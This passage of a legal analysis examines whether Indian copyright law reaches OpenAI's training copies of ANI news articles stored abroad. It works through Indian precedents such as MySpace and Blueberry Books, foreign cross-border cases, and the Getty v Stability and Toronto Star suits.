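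The choice in *Banyan Tree* was between courts in Delhi and Hyderabad, which would have applied the same law. OpenAI's counsel was therefore right that the test does not settle cases where the events took place abroad. It can give a Delhi court jurisdiction over a foreign company that seeks customers in Delhi, but it does not make what the company did in Iowa an act done in India.

The *Banyan Tree* bench also held that a single "trap order", a purchase that a plaintiff arranges to create evidence, was not enough to establish jurisdiction. Kaur (2026), in *ANI v. OpenAI*, points out that the ChatGPT answers in ANI's suit were replies to ANI's own prompts. If ANI had needed Section 20, OpenAI could have argued that ANI had manufactured its own cause of action. ANI avoids that argument by relying on Section 62(2), and OpenAI has plenty of real customers in Delhi anyway.

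### MySpace and the Indian listener

Super Cassettes Industries, the music company better known as T-Series, sued MySpace in 2008. MySpace was an American social network whose users uploaded songs and film clips, many of them belonging to Super Cassettes. According to Justice S. Ravindra Bhat's judgment in *Myspace Inc. v. Super Cassettes Industries Ltd* (2016), MySpace came to India in about 2007 and automatically redirected visitors from India to an Indian version of its site, where they could watch and listen for free. Its software converted the uploaded files into a suitable format and added advertisements.

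MySpace objected that the Delhi court had no jurisdiction. According to SpicyIP's *The Death of Safe Harbour for Intermediaries in India for Copyright Infringement?* (2011), MySpace said that it was based and did business in the United States, did not specifically target Indian users and had no commercial transactions with them. MySpace was using the *Banyan Tree* test as a defence. Its argument implied that anything it did with a song after a user uploaded it took place in the United States.

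Justice Manmohan Singh rejected the objection in July 2011. He wrote that the tort "occurs in India wherein the Indian user goes to the website", in a passage that Justice S. Muralidhar (2013) later quoted in *Blueberry Books and Others Vs Google India Pvt. Ltd. and Others*. MySpace showed that user the work and sent it to his or her computer, which was enough for part of the cause of action to arise in India.

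The judge found that a separate act, listed in Section 14, had taken place in India: the communication of the song to the public. It therefore did not matter where MySpace stored or edited the song. His finding was formally about jurisdiction, but it also located the infringement in India, and he then judged it under Indian law.

According to Justice Bhat, the 2011 judge noted that MySpace's Indian office modified the works and inserted advertisements for Indian viewers, and took this as a sign that MySpace knew about the infringing songs. On appeal, Justice Bhat provisionally thought that software made the changes without human involvement and altered only the format. Even if some of the editing took place in India, that would not help ANI, since nobody has found that OpenAI had staff in India training its models.

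Super Cassettes also made an argument much closer to ANI's training claim. It said that MySpace directly infringed its copyright by copying songs and storing them on its own servers. It relied on Section 51(a)(i), which covers doing anything that only the copyright owner has the right to do. A ruling on that argument might have been a precedent for ANI, but Justice Singh found no prima facie case of direct infringement and left the matter for trial.

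He instead granted the injunction under Section 51(a)(ii), which forbids a person to permit "for profit any place" to be used for unlawfully communicating a work to the public, unless the person had no reason to suspect infringement. He read "any place" to include a space on the web. Even this bold reading cannot extend to training, because a developer that keeps articles on a private server is not giving anyone a place from which to communicate them.

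The Centre for Internet & Society criticized the ruling for holding MySpace liable although it could not have known about each infringing song. The Division Bench largely agreed in December 2016. It set the order aside and told Super Cassettes to identify specific works and their web addresses, after which MySpace would have 36 hours to remove them. The bench considered what MySpace knew and the protection that the Information Technology Act gives online intermediaries. It did not reconsider where the infringement took place, so it neither approved nor rejected Justice Singh's view on that point.

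Still, some of the bench's remarks are useful in the ANI case. Justice Bhat wrote that Section 51 "does not distinguish between virtual space and actual physical space". ANI could quote this if OpenAI argued that the Act was made for printed books. But the remark does not settle which country a virtual space is in, which is the difficulty with OpenAI's servers.

Justice Bhat also worried about companies moving abroad. If Indian law were too strict, he wrote, intermediaries could move to a country with weaker data protection laws while Indians went on using their services. He treated this as a reason to limit their liability, whereas Justice Bansal treated the risk of evasion as a reason to discount the server's location, but neither concern establishes where an act of copying takes place.

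Justice Bhat's remarks on temporary storage are less helpful to ANI. MySpace had relied on the exception in Section 52(1)(b) for transient or incidental copies. He said this covers things like cached data, which a computer generates automatically to make its main task run better, but not files that a website keeps for visitors to retrieve. He also held that the exception, which Parliament added in 2012, did not apply to this dispute, so his reading of it is not binding. His reading would exclude stored training copies, as Ramanujan argued, but cover a web server's momentary copy of a page.

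Amit Sibal, who now represents OpenAI, was Super Cassettes' senior counsel in the appeal, where he argued for an Indian copyright owner against an American website. The two positions do not really conflict. Super Cassettes' songs were reaching listeners in India, and OpenAI can accept everything the 2011 judge said about those listeners while denying that it helps ANI's training claim.

### What the Blueberry bench decided

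The nearest Indian precedent to the training claim, at least geographically, is about a children's app called "Story Time for Kids". In 2012, Blueberry Books, a Delhi publisher, found four of its stories in the app, including *The Lazy Penguin*. It sued the developer and several companies whose stores offered the app, among them Google, Apple and Amazon.

Amazon asked the court to remove it from the suit. It said its app store served only customers in the United States and used technical filters to keep everyone else out. Its records showed 33 downloads, all American, worth about $24.75. A visitor from India could open the product page and see a picture from one of the stories, but could not buy the app.

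If Amazon was right, all the downloads had taken place abroad. Blueberry replied that a copyright owner could sue over an infringement "irrespective of where the infringing activities take place", which is a more ambitious argument than ANI has needed to make.

Justice Muralidhar, who had also written the *Banyan Tree* judgment, rejected this. He described Section 62(2) as a long-arm provision but said the Act operates only within India. The infringing activity therefore "must be shown to have taken place in the territory of India". Being able to see the picture from Delhi was not enough, and Blueberry had in any case complained about downloads, not the picture. He removed Amazon from the suit in November 2013.

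That decision would strongly support OpenAI's position, but a Division Bench set it aside in May 2016. In *Blueberry Books & Ors. vs Google India Pvt. Ltd & Ors*, Justice Bhat (2016) first conceded a point to Amazon: "That the Copyright Act applies territorially is undeniable." He nevertheless held that this did not prevent a Delhi court from hearing the suit.

He reasoned that the grounds for suing in Section 20 of the Code are alternatives, and Amazon did not deny that it did business in India. Amazon wanted the court to require that the activity behind the lawsuit also took place there, but Section 20 has no such requirement.

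Justice Bhat also relied on *Indian Performing Rights Society v. Sanjay Dalia* (2015), in which the Supreme Court limited Section 62(2). After *Dalia*, an owner whose principal office is in the place where the cause of action arose must sue there, and cannot inconvenience the defendant by suing where it has a distant branch office. The limit did not affect Blueberry, which was based in Delhi and had sued there, and it does not affect ANI, whose principal office is also in Delhi.

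Justice Bhat assumed for the sake of argument that Amazon was right and the infringing activity had not occurred in India. He still found jurisdiction, so his decision did not depend on finding an infringement in India or on applying the Indian Act to American downloads.

The judge dealt with Amazon's argument about the reach of the Act in one short paragraph. He said it rested on Amazon's own claims about its filters and sales, which Blueberry disputed. Accepting those claims before trial would mean deciding the case on one party's word. He left Amazon free to raise other defences later.

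The bench decided that the Delhi court had jurisdiction, agreed that the Act is territorial and left the question of where any infringement occurred for trial. In commentary on the ANI dispute, AZB & Partners describe the case as the Division Bench's rejection of a defence similar to OpenAI's, while others count it among the authorities OpenAI cited. Both descriptions are partly right, because ANI can rely on the result and OpenAI on the sentence about territoriality. But AZB's description goes too far if it suggests that the bench rejected Amazon's point as a defence to infringement, since the bench held only that the point was no reason to drop Amazon from the suit.

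If Amazon had then proved at trial that its filters worked and that every customer was American, the Delhi court would have had jurisdiction over Amazon but no infringement in India to which it could apply the Act. OpenAI wants the same result on the training claim.

ANI's suit also differs from *Blueberry*, where the bench was cautious because the parties disagreed about whether anyone in India could download the stories. Here, the storage abroad is undisputed, and the missing evidence concerns the crawling. The court has reason to wait for that evidence before ruling for OpenAI, but its absence hardly justifies ruling against the company.

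The stage of the case matters too. Amazon was asking to leave the suit before trial, when judges give the plaintiff the benefit of the doubt, much as *Exphar* requires for objections to jurisdiction. ANI was asking for an interim injunction, which requires the plaintiff to show a prima facie case, so doubt about where the copying took place should count against ANI. Justice Bansal's refusal to decide the point "at this stage" suits an application like Amazon's better than one like ANI's. In his defence, the court had framed the issue as one of jurisdiction, and he was partly answering it on those terms.

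### Telegram's records in Singapore

Neetu Singh writes books and teaches courses for India's competitive examinations. People were sharing copies of her books and lectures on the messaging service Telegram, through channels whose operators she could not identify. Telegram removed channels she reported, but new ones kept appearing. She asked the Delhi High Court to make Telegram disclose who was running them.

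Telegram refused, saying it kept the information on servers in Singapore, whose data protection law prevented it from handing over users' details. In August 2022, Justice Prathiba Singh ordered it to disclose, in a sealed cover, the phone numbers, IP addresses and email addresses it held for the operators. She read the Singapore law as allowing disclosure for legal proceedings. Telegram later supplied details of some of the channels' administrators.

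The judge had experience of this kind of argument. As an advocate, she had represented Blueberry Books against Amazon.

Her decision contains the broadest language in any of these cases. According to Kaur's summary, Justice Bansal used it to support the view that copyright owners must have a remedy and that courts should apply territoriality flexibly in an age of cloud computing. Taken out of context, this language could justify applying Indian law to almost any copy on almost any server.

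In context, it is much narrower. The infringers ran the channels and sent copied material to their subscribers. The courses prepared students for Indian examinations, so most of those subscribers were presumably in India. Under the approach in the 2011 MySpace ruling, the channel operators were communicating the works to the public in India, wherever Telegram's servers were.

Singapore mattered because Telegram kept its records of the operators there. The Delhi court had to decide whether it could order a company that did business in India to produce records held abroad, which is a question about the court's power over Telegram. Courts regularly order companies before them to produce documents from foreign offices, and doing so does not apply domestic copyright law to what happens in those offices. Justice Prathiba Singh did not hold that Telegram infringed Indian copyright by storing a lecture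 in Singapore.

Her concern about leaving owners without a remedy was also more urgent than ANI's, because Neetu Singh could not sue the operators in any country without knowing their names, unless perhaps a court in Singapore first made Telegram identify them. ANI knows who trained ChatGPT and can sue in the United States.

ANI can best use the case to support the common-sense rule that a company earning money from Indian users should not escape an Indian court by pointing to a data centre in another country. *Blueberry* supports that rule, but OpenAI is already before a Delhi court. ANI needs a reason to apply the Indian Act to what OpenAI did elsewhere, and an order to disclose names does not provide one.

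### Copies that nobody in India can open

The cases can be compared by what would happen if the foreign company shut out its Indian users. MySpace told the Division Bench that the 2011 order would in effect force it to block its website in India. Doing so would have stopped its songs from reaching Indian listeners and ended the infringement that Justice Manmohan Singh identified. Amazon argued that it had already shut out Indian customers. If Telegram had blocked the channels in India, students there would no longer have received the copied lectures through them.

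The infringement ANI alleges in its training claim does not depend on Indian users, so a court cannot place it in India by pointing to them, the way the judge did in the 2011 MySpace case. If OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in India tomorrow, the output claim would cover only past answers, but every training copy would still be on OpenAI's server in America.

Reproduction is a separate right from communication to the public, and a copy can infringe even if nobody reads it. The lack of an Indian audience therefore does not defeat ANI's training claim, but without one ANI needs another reason to treat the reproduction as taking place in India.

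ANI might also argue that, for consistency, if Indian courts disregard a foreign server's location when a work comes into India, that location should not protect a company that takes a work out. But the judge in the MySpace case could disregard the server because he had found an infringing act at the user's computer in India. In the training claim, the only restricted act Justice Bansal identified is storing the article, which OpenAI does on the server. If a court disregards the server, it has no infringing act left to place in India.

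These precedents would help ANI more if ChatGPT reproduced a stored ANI article for a user in India, because OpenAI would then be delivering protected text to that user much as MySpace delivered songs. But that would help ANI only with its output claim.

No later Indian decision seems to fill the gap. Conflict of Laws' *Navigating Global Jurisdiction The Indian Courts Approach to Online IP Infringement* discusses a Delhi dispute between the publisher of the Hindustan Times and the holders of the domain name hindustan.com, who had also gone to court in the United States. But that was a trade mark case, and the Delhi court based its jurisdiction on Section 134 of the Trade Marks Act, the counterpart of Section 62(2). AZB & Partners call the July ruling the first in India to examine how territorial principles apply to training AI across borders.

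The existing cases also differ in authority. The Division Bench hearing ANI's appeal does not have to follow the 2011 MySpace ruling or the Telegram decision, because single judges decided both. *Blueberry* has more authority because a Division Bench decided it, and one Division Bench ordinarily follows another or refers the question to a larger bench. Its binding ruling is on jurisdiction. Justice Bhat's sentence about territoriality was arguably unnecessary to the result, so the present bench could treat it as a passing remark, but it would need a good reason to contradict it. None of the three decisions came after a full trial.

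The Indian precedents therefore give ANI strong support for suing OpenAI in Delhi and reasonable support for applying Indian law to what ChatGPT shows its users there. They give very little support for applying that law to an article that OpenAI stored in America and no Indian user could open. On that question, the most ANI can fairly take from these cases is that *Blueberry* allows a court to wait for evidence about where the copying took place.

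## Foreign cases on acts that cross a border, applied to one ANI article

There is no Indian precedent on copying across a border. The nearest guidance comes from North American and European courts that have had to decide where other cross-border acts took place. Their decisions don't bind an Indian judge, but they offer four tests: where the act is completed, where it begins, where its audience is, and whether it has a real and substantial connection with the country. The leading decisions concern showing television programmes, communicating music to the public and a special European right in databases, not the reproduction right, so the tests do not apply neatly to a crawler.

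### Where the act is completed

The strictest test comes from *Allarcom Pay Television, Ltd. v. General Instrument Corp.* (1995), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Allarcom had the exclusive right to show many Hollywood films on subscription television in Western Canada. Showtime, an American channel, held rights to many of the same films for the United States only, but its satellite signal also reached Western Canada, where people watched it with altered decoders. Allarcom said that Showtime and General Instrument, which made the decoders, knew about this and profited from it.

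By the time of the appeal, Allarcom had dropped its copyright claim and was suing under California law, including for unfair competition. The defendants wanted American copyright law to apply because it overrides some state-law claims. The trial judge agreed, reasoning that American copyright law covers an infringement that begins in the United States and ends abroad.

The Ninth Circuit reversed. A year earlier, it had held in *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathe* that at least one infringement must be "completed entirely within the United States". If Showtime's broadcasts infringed at all, the infringement was complete only when someone in Canada received and watched them. American copyright law therefore did not apply, and Allarcom could continue with its state-law claims.

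An Indian court that used this test would find for OpenAI if the crawler ran in America, because a copy saved to a disk in Iowa is not completed in India. But the court in *Allarcom* did not have to decide whether anyone was liable for infringement, and its ruling helped the company that was complaining of piracy. The word "entirely" could also leave a broadcast that crosses a border outside both countries' copyright laws. If Canada had the same rule, a Canadian court could say that the showing was not entirely within Canada either, since the broadcast came from the United States.

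### Where the act begins

Five years later a New York appeals court reached the opposite result on similar facts. In *National Football League v. PrimeTime 24* (2000), an American company picked up broadcasts of football games in the United States and sent them by satellite to viewers in Canada. The court held that the company had infringed American copyright because sending the signal up to the satellite was "a step in the process" by which the games reached the public.

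This resembles the chain-of-events reasoning in the July ruling. The work also left the country whose law its owner relied on, as ANI says its articles did. But PrimeTime itself sent the games from the United States, whereas a server belonging to ANI or one of its subscribers sent the ANI article to the crawler.

In 1995 SOCAN, a society that collects royalties for composers, asked Canada's Copyright Board to approve a tariff for music on the internet and wanted service providers to pay it. The Board decided that a communication occurs in Canada only if it comes from a server there, except perhaps when the provider of the music specifically aims it at Canadians. When the dispute reached the Supreme Court of Canada in *SOCAN c. Assoc. canadienne des fournisseurs Internet* (2004), eight of the nine judges called the Board's rule "too rigid and mechanical a test". Justice Louis LeBel preferred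 to keep it so that internet users could know with some certainty whether Canadian copyright law applied to them.

An origin rule usually helps foreign defendants, since it places the act where their own server is, but it could work against a defendant that runs a crawler. If the origin is the server that holds the work, and ANI's server is in India, the transmission of an ANI article to OpenAI begins in India.

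ANI would still have to explain why OpenAI is responsible for that transmission. Justice Ian Binnie wrote for the Canadian majority that the person who communicates a work is "the sender, not the recipient". OpenAI was the recipient here. If the act instead begins with the crawler's request, it begins wherever the crawler is.

### Where the audience is

In the European case, the organisers of English and Scottish league football had a database called Football Live, which recorded goals, cards and substitutions as they happened. They accused Sportradar, a German company, of copying this data onto its own server and sending it to British customers of betting sites such as bet365. Sportradar said that it had generated its data independently, and argued that its transmissions took place only where its server was.

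EU law gives anyone who invests substantially in a database the right to prevent "extraction", which means transferring all or a substantial part of the contents to another medium, and "re-utilisation", which means making the contents available to the public. In *Football Dataco v Sportradar* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled only on re-utilisation.

The judges described re-utilisation as a series of operations, from putting the data online to sending it to users, which may take place in different countries. They held that it took place in Britain if Sportradar intended to target the public there, and that there had to be evidence of that intention. It was not enough that people in Britain could open the website or that the server sent data to a British computer on request. The English match data might be such evidence. So might contracts with betting companies that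 Sportradar knew served Britain, especially if its fees reflected the size of their British business.

American law moved in a similar direction with *Spanski Enterprises, Inc. v. Telewizja Polska, S.A.* (2018), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., about the right to perform a work in public. Poland's national broadcaster had granted Spanski, a Canadian company, the exclusive right to show one of its channels' programmes in North and South America. The broadcaster's website was supposed to block visitors whose network addresses were on those continents. The broadcaster's staff deliberately removed the block from 51 episodes, and one of Spanski's lawyers watched them in New York. The trial court awarded Spanski $3,060,000.

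The broadcaster argued on appeal that it had done nothing in the United States. Judge David Tatel applied a two-step test that the US Supreme Court had developed for other statutes. A court first asks whether the statute applies abroad, and both sides accepted that the American Copyright Act does not. The court then identifies the statute's "focus", meaning what it regulates or protects, and asks where the relevant conduct took place. The judge said the Copyright Act focuses on protecting the owner's exclusive rights. The right at issue was public performance, and the performance took place on screens in the United States.

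The broadcaster replied that there were two performances, its own in Poland and the viewer's in America. The D.C. Circuit rejected this because it would mean that a broadcaster performs a work merely by transmitting it "into the void", even if nobody sees it.

Under either decision, ChatGPT's answers to users in Delhi are easy to treat as acts in India, because OpenAI sells subscriptions there. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a training copy, which has no audience. Targeting in these cases concerns the people to whom the defendant sends a work, and a crawler gathering pages for a private collection doesn't send them to the public. ANI would face this difficulty if it argued that OpenAI had targeted ANI's website.

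Both courts also worried about evasion, as Justice Bansal did. The American government told the D.C. judges that television stations in San Diego and El Paso could avoid American licences by moving their antennas to Tijuana and Ciudad Juárez. The example is persuasive because the stations would keep their American audiences after the move, but it fits a training copy less well because a training copy has no audience.

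### A real and substantial connection

Justice Binnie's test was more flexible than the Board's. He wrote that an internet communication that crosses a border occurs in at least two countries, the one it is sent from and the one it is received in. He took the idea from *Libman* (1985), a fraud case in which salespeople in Toronto sold shares to Americans by telephone. The accused argued that any crime had occurred in the United States. The Canadian judges held that it was enough that a significant portion of the activities had taken place in Canada, because the transaction was "both here and there".

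Canada can apply its copyright law to an internet transmission that has a real and substantial connection with the country. Relevant factors include the locations of the content provider, the host server, the intermediaries and the end user, and their weight varies with the dispute.

ANI would do best under this test. It could point to its own location, to OpenAI's Indian customers and, if its web server is in India, to the place from which the article came. But the factors suit a case in which a content provider is accused of sending out somebody else's work. Here ANI is the content provider, the host carries ANI's own site, and the end user is a machine in America. Justice Binnie also remarked that, after a transmission, the user has a work "that was not there before", and after a crawl the new copy is on the machine in America.

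The Supreme Court of Canada also treated connection and liability as separate questions. A sufficient connection means that Canada may apply its law, but whether Parliament has made a particular person liable depends on the words of the statute. The judges presume that Parliament did not intend a law to apply abroad unless it said so or clearly implied it. Separating the two questions in this way closely resembles the distinction in *GVK* between what India's Parliament can regulate and what it has regulated.

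The Canadian decision depended largely on the wording of Canada's statute, under which someone who merely supplies the means for another person to communicate a work does not communicate it. Service providers therefore owed no royalties for carrying music or for making temporary copies to speed up delivery. Justice Binnie left open whether a foreign company that supplied music to Canadians would be liable.

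### When two countries' laws apply at once

Under the Canadian test, the laws of both the sending and receiving countries can govern one transmission. Justice Binnie accepted this and compared it to overlapping taxes. He thought governments should deal with the overlap by treaty, and judges should not strain to find a reason why one country's law did not apply.

The European judges were less clear. An English court had asked them whether Sportradar's act took place where its server was, where the user was, or in both places. They answered that it took place "at least" where the user was, if Sportradar had targeted the public there. *A Game of One Half* (2012), which the Society for Computers and Law published on the day of the judgment, noted that they had declined to answer fully about the server's country. Advocate General Pedro Cruz Villalón, who advised the judges before they ruled, had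 proposed that the act took place in every country where a necessary step occurred.

Because the same act may count as copying in both countries, OpenAI cannot prove that it copied nothing in India just by proving that it copied ANI's articles in the United States. It might have to defend the same copy as fair use under American law and as fair dealing under Indian law. The rule in *Allarcom* would avoid this overlap, because an infringement that must be complete within a single country cannot easily occur in two.

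### From showing a work to copying it

Football Dataco's complaint had the same two parts as ANI's suit. It alleged that Sportradar copied data onto a server in another country, which resembles ANI's training claim, and then sent the data to users in Britain, which resembles ANI's output claim. The judges decided only where the sending took place.

The judges did hear arguments about extraction, the closest European equivalent to copying. Spain's government said extraction takes place where the receiving database is located. At the hearing, the European Commission said extraction and re-utilisation had each taken place in both countries. The Advocate General thought it unnecessary to classify the uploading, since the English court had asked only about sending. Spain's answer would place OpenAI's copying in America, and the Commission's might place part of it in India.

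The Advocate General's reasoning about re-utilisation is probably the best foreign support for Justice Bansal's chain. He too wrote of a "chain of actions", and said that each action had meaning only as part of the whole. If copying works the same way, it could be treated as occurring in every country where a necessary step took place, including India if the web server was there.

But re-utilisation is defined as making data available to the public, so it naturally includes every step that helps the data reach them. Sportradar and its customers also carried out the steps themselves, whereas with a crawler in America, the only step that has to happen in India is the publisher's own server answering a request.

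The American method leads to a different result. India's Act, like the American one, centres on a list of exclusive rights, and the right relevant to the training claim is reproduction. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's test, as the D.C. Circuit quotes it, a case is extraterritorial if the conduct relevant to the statute's focus occurred abroad, "regardless of any other conduct" at home. Access and transmission would be other conduct, so the training claim would still be extraterritorial if the reproduction occurred abroad.

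An Indian court doesn't have to adopt the American method. But Justice Bansal starts from the same rule, that the Act doesn't apply abroad, so he needs a way to decide which conduct has to occur in India, and the chain-of-events reasoning doesn't provide one. ANI's best reply would be that the reproduction itself began on an Indian server.

### One article, step by step

Suppose ANI published a 400-word report on a train delay in March 2023, and OpenAI used it to train a model. Some of the facts about where each step happened are on record. According to Bar and Bench, OpenAI said in its first reply to the suit that ChatGPT's servers and training data were outside India. The July ruling puts the storage in the United States. AZB & Partners note that Justice Bansal treated the articles as taken from ANI's own freely available website.

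The remaining facts are assumptions: the web server is in Delhi, the crawler and the training computers are in Iowa, and the finished model runs in Texas and answers a user in Delhi.

The table gives the country where each test would place a step, supposing that the step is a restricted act at all.

| Step | Likely place | Where completed | Where begun | Where the audience is | Real and substantial connection |
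|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Iowa to Delhi | No restricted act | No restricted act | No restricted act | No restricted act |
| Transmission | Delhi to Iowa | US | India | No audience | US, arguably India too |
| Receipt and storage | Iowa | US | US, or India if copying begins on ANI's server | No audience | US, arguably India too |
| Cleaning and tokenising | Iowa | US | US | No audience | US |
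| Training | Iowa | US | US | No audience | US |
| Deployment | Iowa to Texas | US | US | No audience yet | US |
| Answering a user | Texas to Delhi | India | US | India | India and US |

The request contains the page's address and none of ANI's text, so it copies nothing. In response, the server in Delhi reads the article into memory and sends it out in packets. A packet typically holds up to about 1,500 characters, so no single packet contains the whole article. The machine in Iowa reassembles the text and saves it. ANI's argument for Indian law is strongest for this transfer, because it is the only step before the answer in which the article crosses the border.

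After that, OpenAI works from the copy in Iowa. Its software strips out the menus and advertisements and turns the report into perhaps 500 or 600 numbered tokens. Software can turn those numbers back into words, so the tokenised file is probably another copy, but OpenAI makes it in America from a file that is already there. Only the article's history connects this copy with India. If that were enough, Indian law would cover every later copy of an Indian article, no matter who made it or where.

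During training, the computers load the tokens into memory many times and adjust the model's internal values. OpenAI then copies the finished model to the servers in Texas. This copying would reproduce the report only if the model had memorised a substantial part of it, and the parties dispute whether it did.

On the assumed facts, when a user in Delhi asks about the delay, the model generates its answer in Texas and the user reads it in Delhi. According to a summary of the July ruling by BananaIP, an Indian law firm, the responses "were generated and accessed" within the Delhi court's area. The assumed answer is only accessed there, but an audience test requires only access. The answer must also repeat enough of ANI's wording to infringe, and a reply that gives only the length and cause of the delay would not.

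### If the page came from a copy abroad

Now suppose ANI uses a content delivery network, and the crawler receives the report from a copy in Chicago. The transmission begins and ends in the United States, so the origin test no longer helps ANI. The connection test could still help, since the publisher and many of OpenAI's customers are in India, but none of OpenAI's copying crosses the Indian border.

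ANI could cite the Canadian judges' view that a temporary copy made for speed should not change the legal position between the provider of a work and its user. On that view, the report would still come from Delhi despite the copy in Chicago. But the judges were explaining why Canadian service providers owed no royalties, and the lower appeal court had said that the location of such a copy could itself be a connecting factor.

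A similar problem arises if OpenAI took the report from Common Crawl, which keeps its archive on Amazon's servers in Virginia. Common Crawl would then have made the copy that crossed the border, and OpenAI would have copied the report from Virginia to Iowa.

These variations show a weakness in the origin test, which could make the reach of Indian copyright law depend on which hosting company ANI had hired, or on whether the copy in Chicago had expired that morning. The Court of Justice of the European Union refused to rely on a server's location alone, partly because it can be difficult to determine.

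### If the crawler ran in India

The case would change much more if the crawler were in Mumbai and saved the report on a disk there before sending it to Iowa, because OpenAI would then have completed a copy in India. Even under *Allarcom*, Indian law could apply to that copy. The audience test would still be inconclusive, but ANI would hardly need it, because the copying would not have crossed a border.

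OpenAI might say the machine in Mumbai only relayed the page and never stored it for more than a moment. The exception for transient or incidental storage could cover a true relay, but probably not a crawler that built up a file of articles and sent it to America each night. ANI would need the crawler's logs, or testimony from whoever ran it.

Even if ANI proved that its article was copied in Mumbai, the Indian Act would not automatically cover the later copies in Iowa. American courts have faced a similar problem when awarding money. In *Los Angeles News Service v. Reuters* (1998), a company had copied news footage in New York and sent it to subscribers abroad. The appeals court that had decided *Allarcom* let the footage's owner claim profits from the foreign use, because they resulted from a completed infringement in the United States. If an Indian court did the same, one brief copy in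 Mumbai could support a claim to part of what OpenAI earned from training in America. ANI would first have to defeat the fair dealing defence, and then show how much of those earnings came from its articles.

### If the model answered from India

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that business customers could choose to store their data in India. The offer covers what customers type and upload. It does not mean OpenAI keeps its training data in India or runs its models there, so the idea that a model answers from a data centre in Mumbai is also an assumption.

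On that assumption, an answer to a user in Delhi begins and ends in India, so all four tests would place it there, including the origin test that Sportradar wanted. Deployment would change too, because OpenAI would complete a copy of the model in Mumbai, but this matters for copyright only if the model contains ANI's text. The steps from the request to the training would not move.

Live search might make a bigger difference. If the system in Mumbai fetched a current ANI report to answer a question, it would copy the report onto a machine in India. Justice Bansal thought ChatGPT had probably found the fourteen articles in ANI's complaint by live search, so this variation is closer to ANI's evidence than the training example is. OpenAI could again rely on the exception for transient copies, but using a report to write a new answer seems more than a technical step in transmitting it. ANI would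 then have a reproduction in India to complain about, though in its output claim rather than its training claim.

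## How other countries treat AI models trained elsewhere

Since the cases behind those four tests, courts in England, Canada and Germany have dealt with AI models trained abroad, and the European Union has imposed a copyright duty on companies that sell such models there. None of these courts has made a final ruling that its own country's law governs copies made on a foreign server during training, which is the ruling ANI wants in Delhi. But they considered several other connections between a model and a country, some of which ANI could prove.

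### A London company that trained its model abroad

Getty Images, an American picture agency, sued Stability AI in London in 2023. Getty alleged that the developers had copied millions of its photographs from the web to train Stable Diffusion, Stability's model for generating images from written prompts. The English court had jurisdiction because Stability has its head office in London, but the place of copying was a problem for Getty. The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives an owner the exclusive right to do certain acts "in the United Kingdom", so a London company that copies a photograph in America does not infringe that right.

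Stability tried to have the training claim dismissed before trial, saying the training had taken place on computers outside the UK. In December 2023 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith wrote that Stability's evidence, taken on its face, strongly supported this. She still let the claim go to trial, because some material, including public remarks by Stability's chief executive, suggested otherwise, and Stability's internal documents might show more once disclosed. Getty needed only a real prospect of winning at that stage.

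Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* reports that, by the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training or development in the UK. Getty gave up the training claim. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge later had the court's order record that Getty had withdrawn the claim at the very end and that she had not decided it.

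Scaria mentioned this episode to the Delhi court in support of OpenAI, but it is weak authority. Getty conceded a point of fact, and no judge ruled on the law. The concession also makes most sense under a statute that confines the owner's rights to acts in the United Kingdom. Section 14 of the Indian Act has no such wording, although Justice Bansal accepts that the Act has the same limit. ANI's best argument is that copying can begin on a web server in one country and end on a computer in another, and the English court did not decide that question.

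The 2023 ruling is more useful to ANI. The English judge, like the *Blueberry* bench in Delhi, would not accept a defendant's account of where events took place before the other side had seen the documents. ANI could ask for the same chance to find out who ran the crawler and where, although Getty had that chance and found nothing it could use.

### An infringing copy with no copy inside it

Getty had a second copyright claim that did not depend on where the training took place. Under the 1988 Act, a person infringes copyright by importing an infringing copy into the UK, or by dealing in one there, if they know or have reason to believe that the copy is infringing. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Getty said Stable Diffusion met this test because producing the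 model's weights in the UK would have infringed its copyright. The weights are the internal values that training adjusts, and people in the UK could download them.

Stability replied that an "article" had to be a physical object. On 4 November 2025, the judge held that the word can also cover something intangible, such as a file. This mattered to copyright owners because a developer could otherwise avoid the import rules by sending a model over the internet instead of on a disk.

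Getty argued that a model could be an "infringing copy" without containing its photographs, because making the model involved copying them. It lost on this point because the judge held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. In *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025), the Canadian copyright lawyer Barry Sookman describes the judge's finding that the trained models did not store Getty's images as central to the decision.

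On the judge's view, Stable Diffusion's weights are like notes that a student writes in her own words after studying from an illegally photocopied textbook. The photocopy infringes, and she could not have written the notes without it, but the notes are not a copy of the textbook.

In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and for intangible articles such as software (Tobitt, Press Gazette, 2025). Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025) describes the issue for the Court of Appeal as whether an AI model is an "infringing copy" under the 1988 Act. The training claim is not part of the appeal. Hogan Lovells listed the appeal as pending in May 2026, and no decision appears to have been published since.

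If Getty won, a model trained abroad could be an infringing copy in the UK even if it had memorised nothing. ANI could cite that result to support an import claim under Section 51(b) of the Indian Act, but the two Acts define an infringing copy differently. Under the British definition, an article is an infringing copy if making it infringed copyright, which allows Getty's argument about the process. The Indian definition requires a "reproduction" of the work. An Indian judge could therefore accept Getty's reading of British law and still hold that a model without ANI's text in it is not an infringing copy in India.

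### The same objection in Ontario

In November 2024, the same month ANI sued, a group of Canadian news publishers including the Toronto Star filed a similar suit against OpenAI in Ontario. They alleged copyright infringement, breach of contract and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at their expense). OpenAI wanted an American court to hear the case. According to The Canadian Press' *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario* (2025), OpenAI said it was not located in Ontario, did no business there, and had done its crawling and training elsewhere.

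Justice Kimmel of the Ontario Superior Court rejected most of OpenAI's objections to being sued in Ontario in *Toronto Star v. OpenAI* on 7 November 2025. She found that the court had jurisdiction over six OpenAI companies (Wolanski and Taillieu, *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use*) and dismissed the claims against four others. She also refused to send the case to the United States as the more convenient place for a trial.

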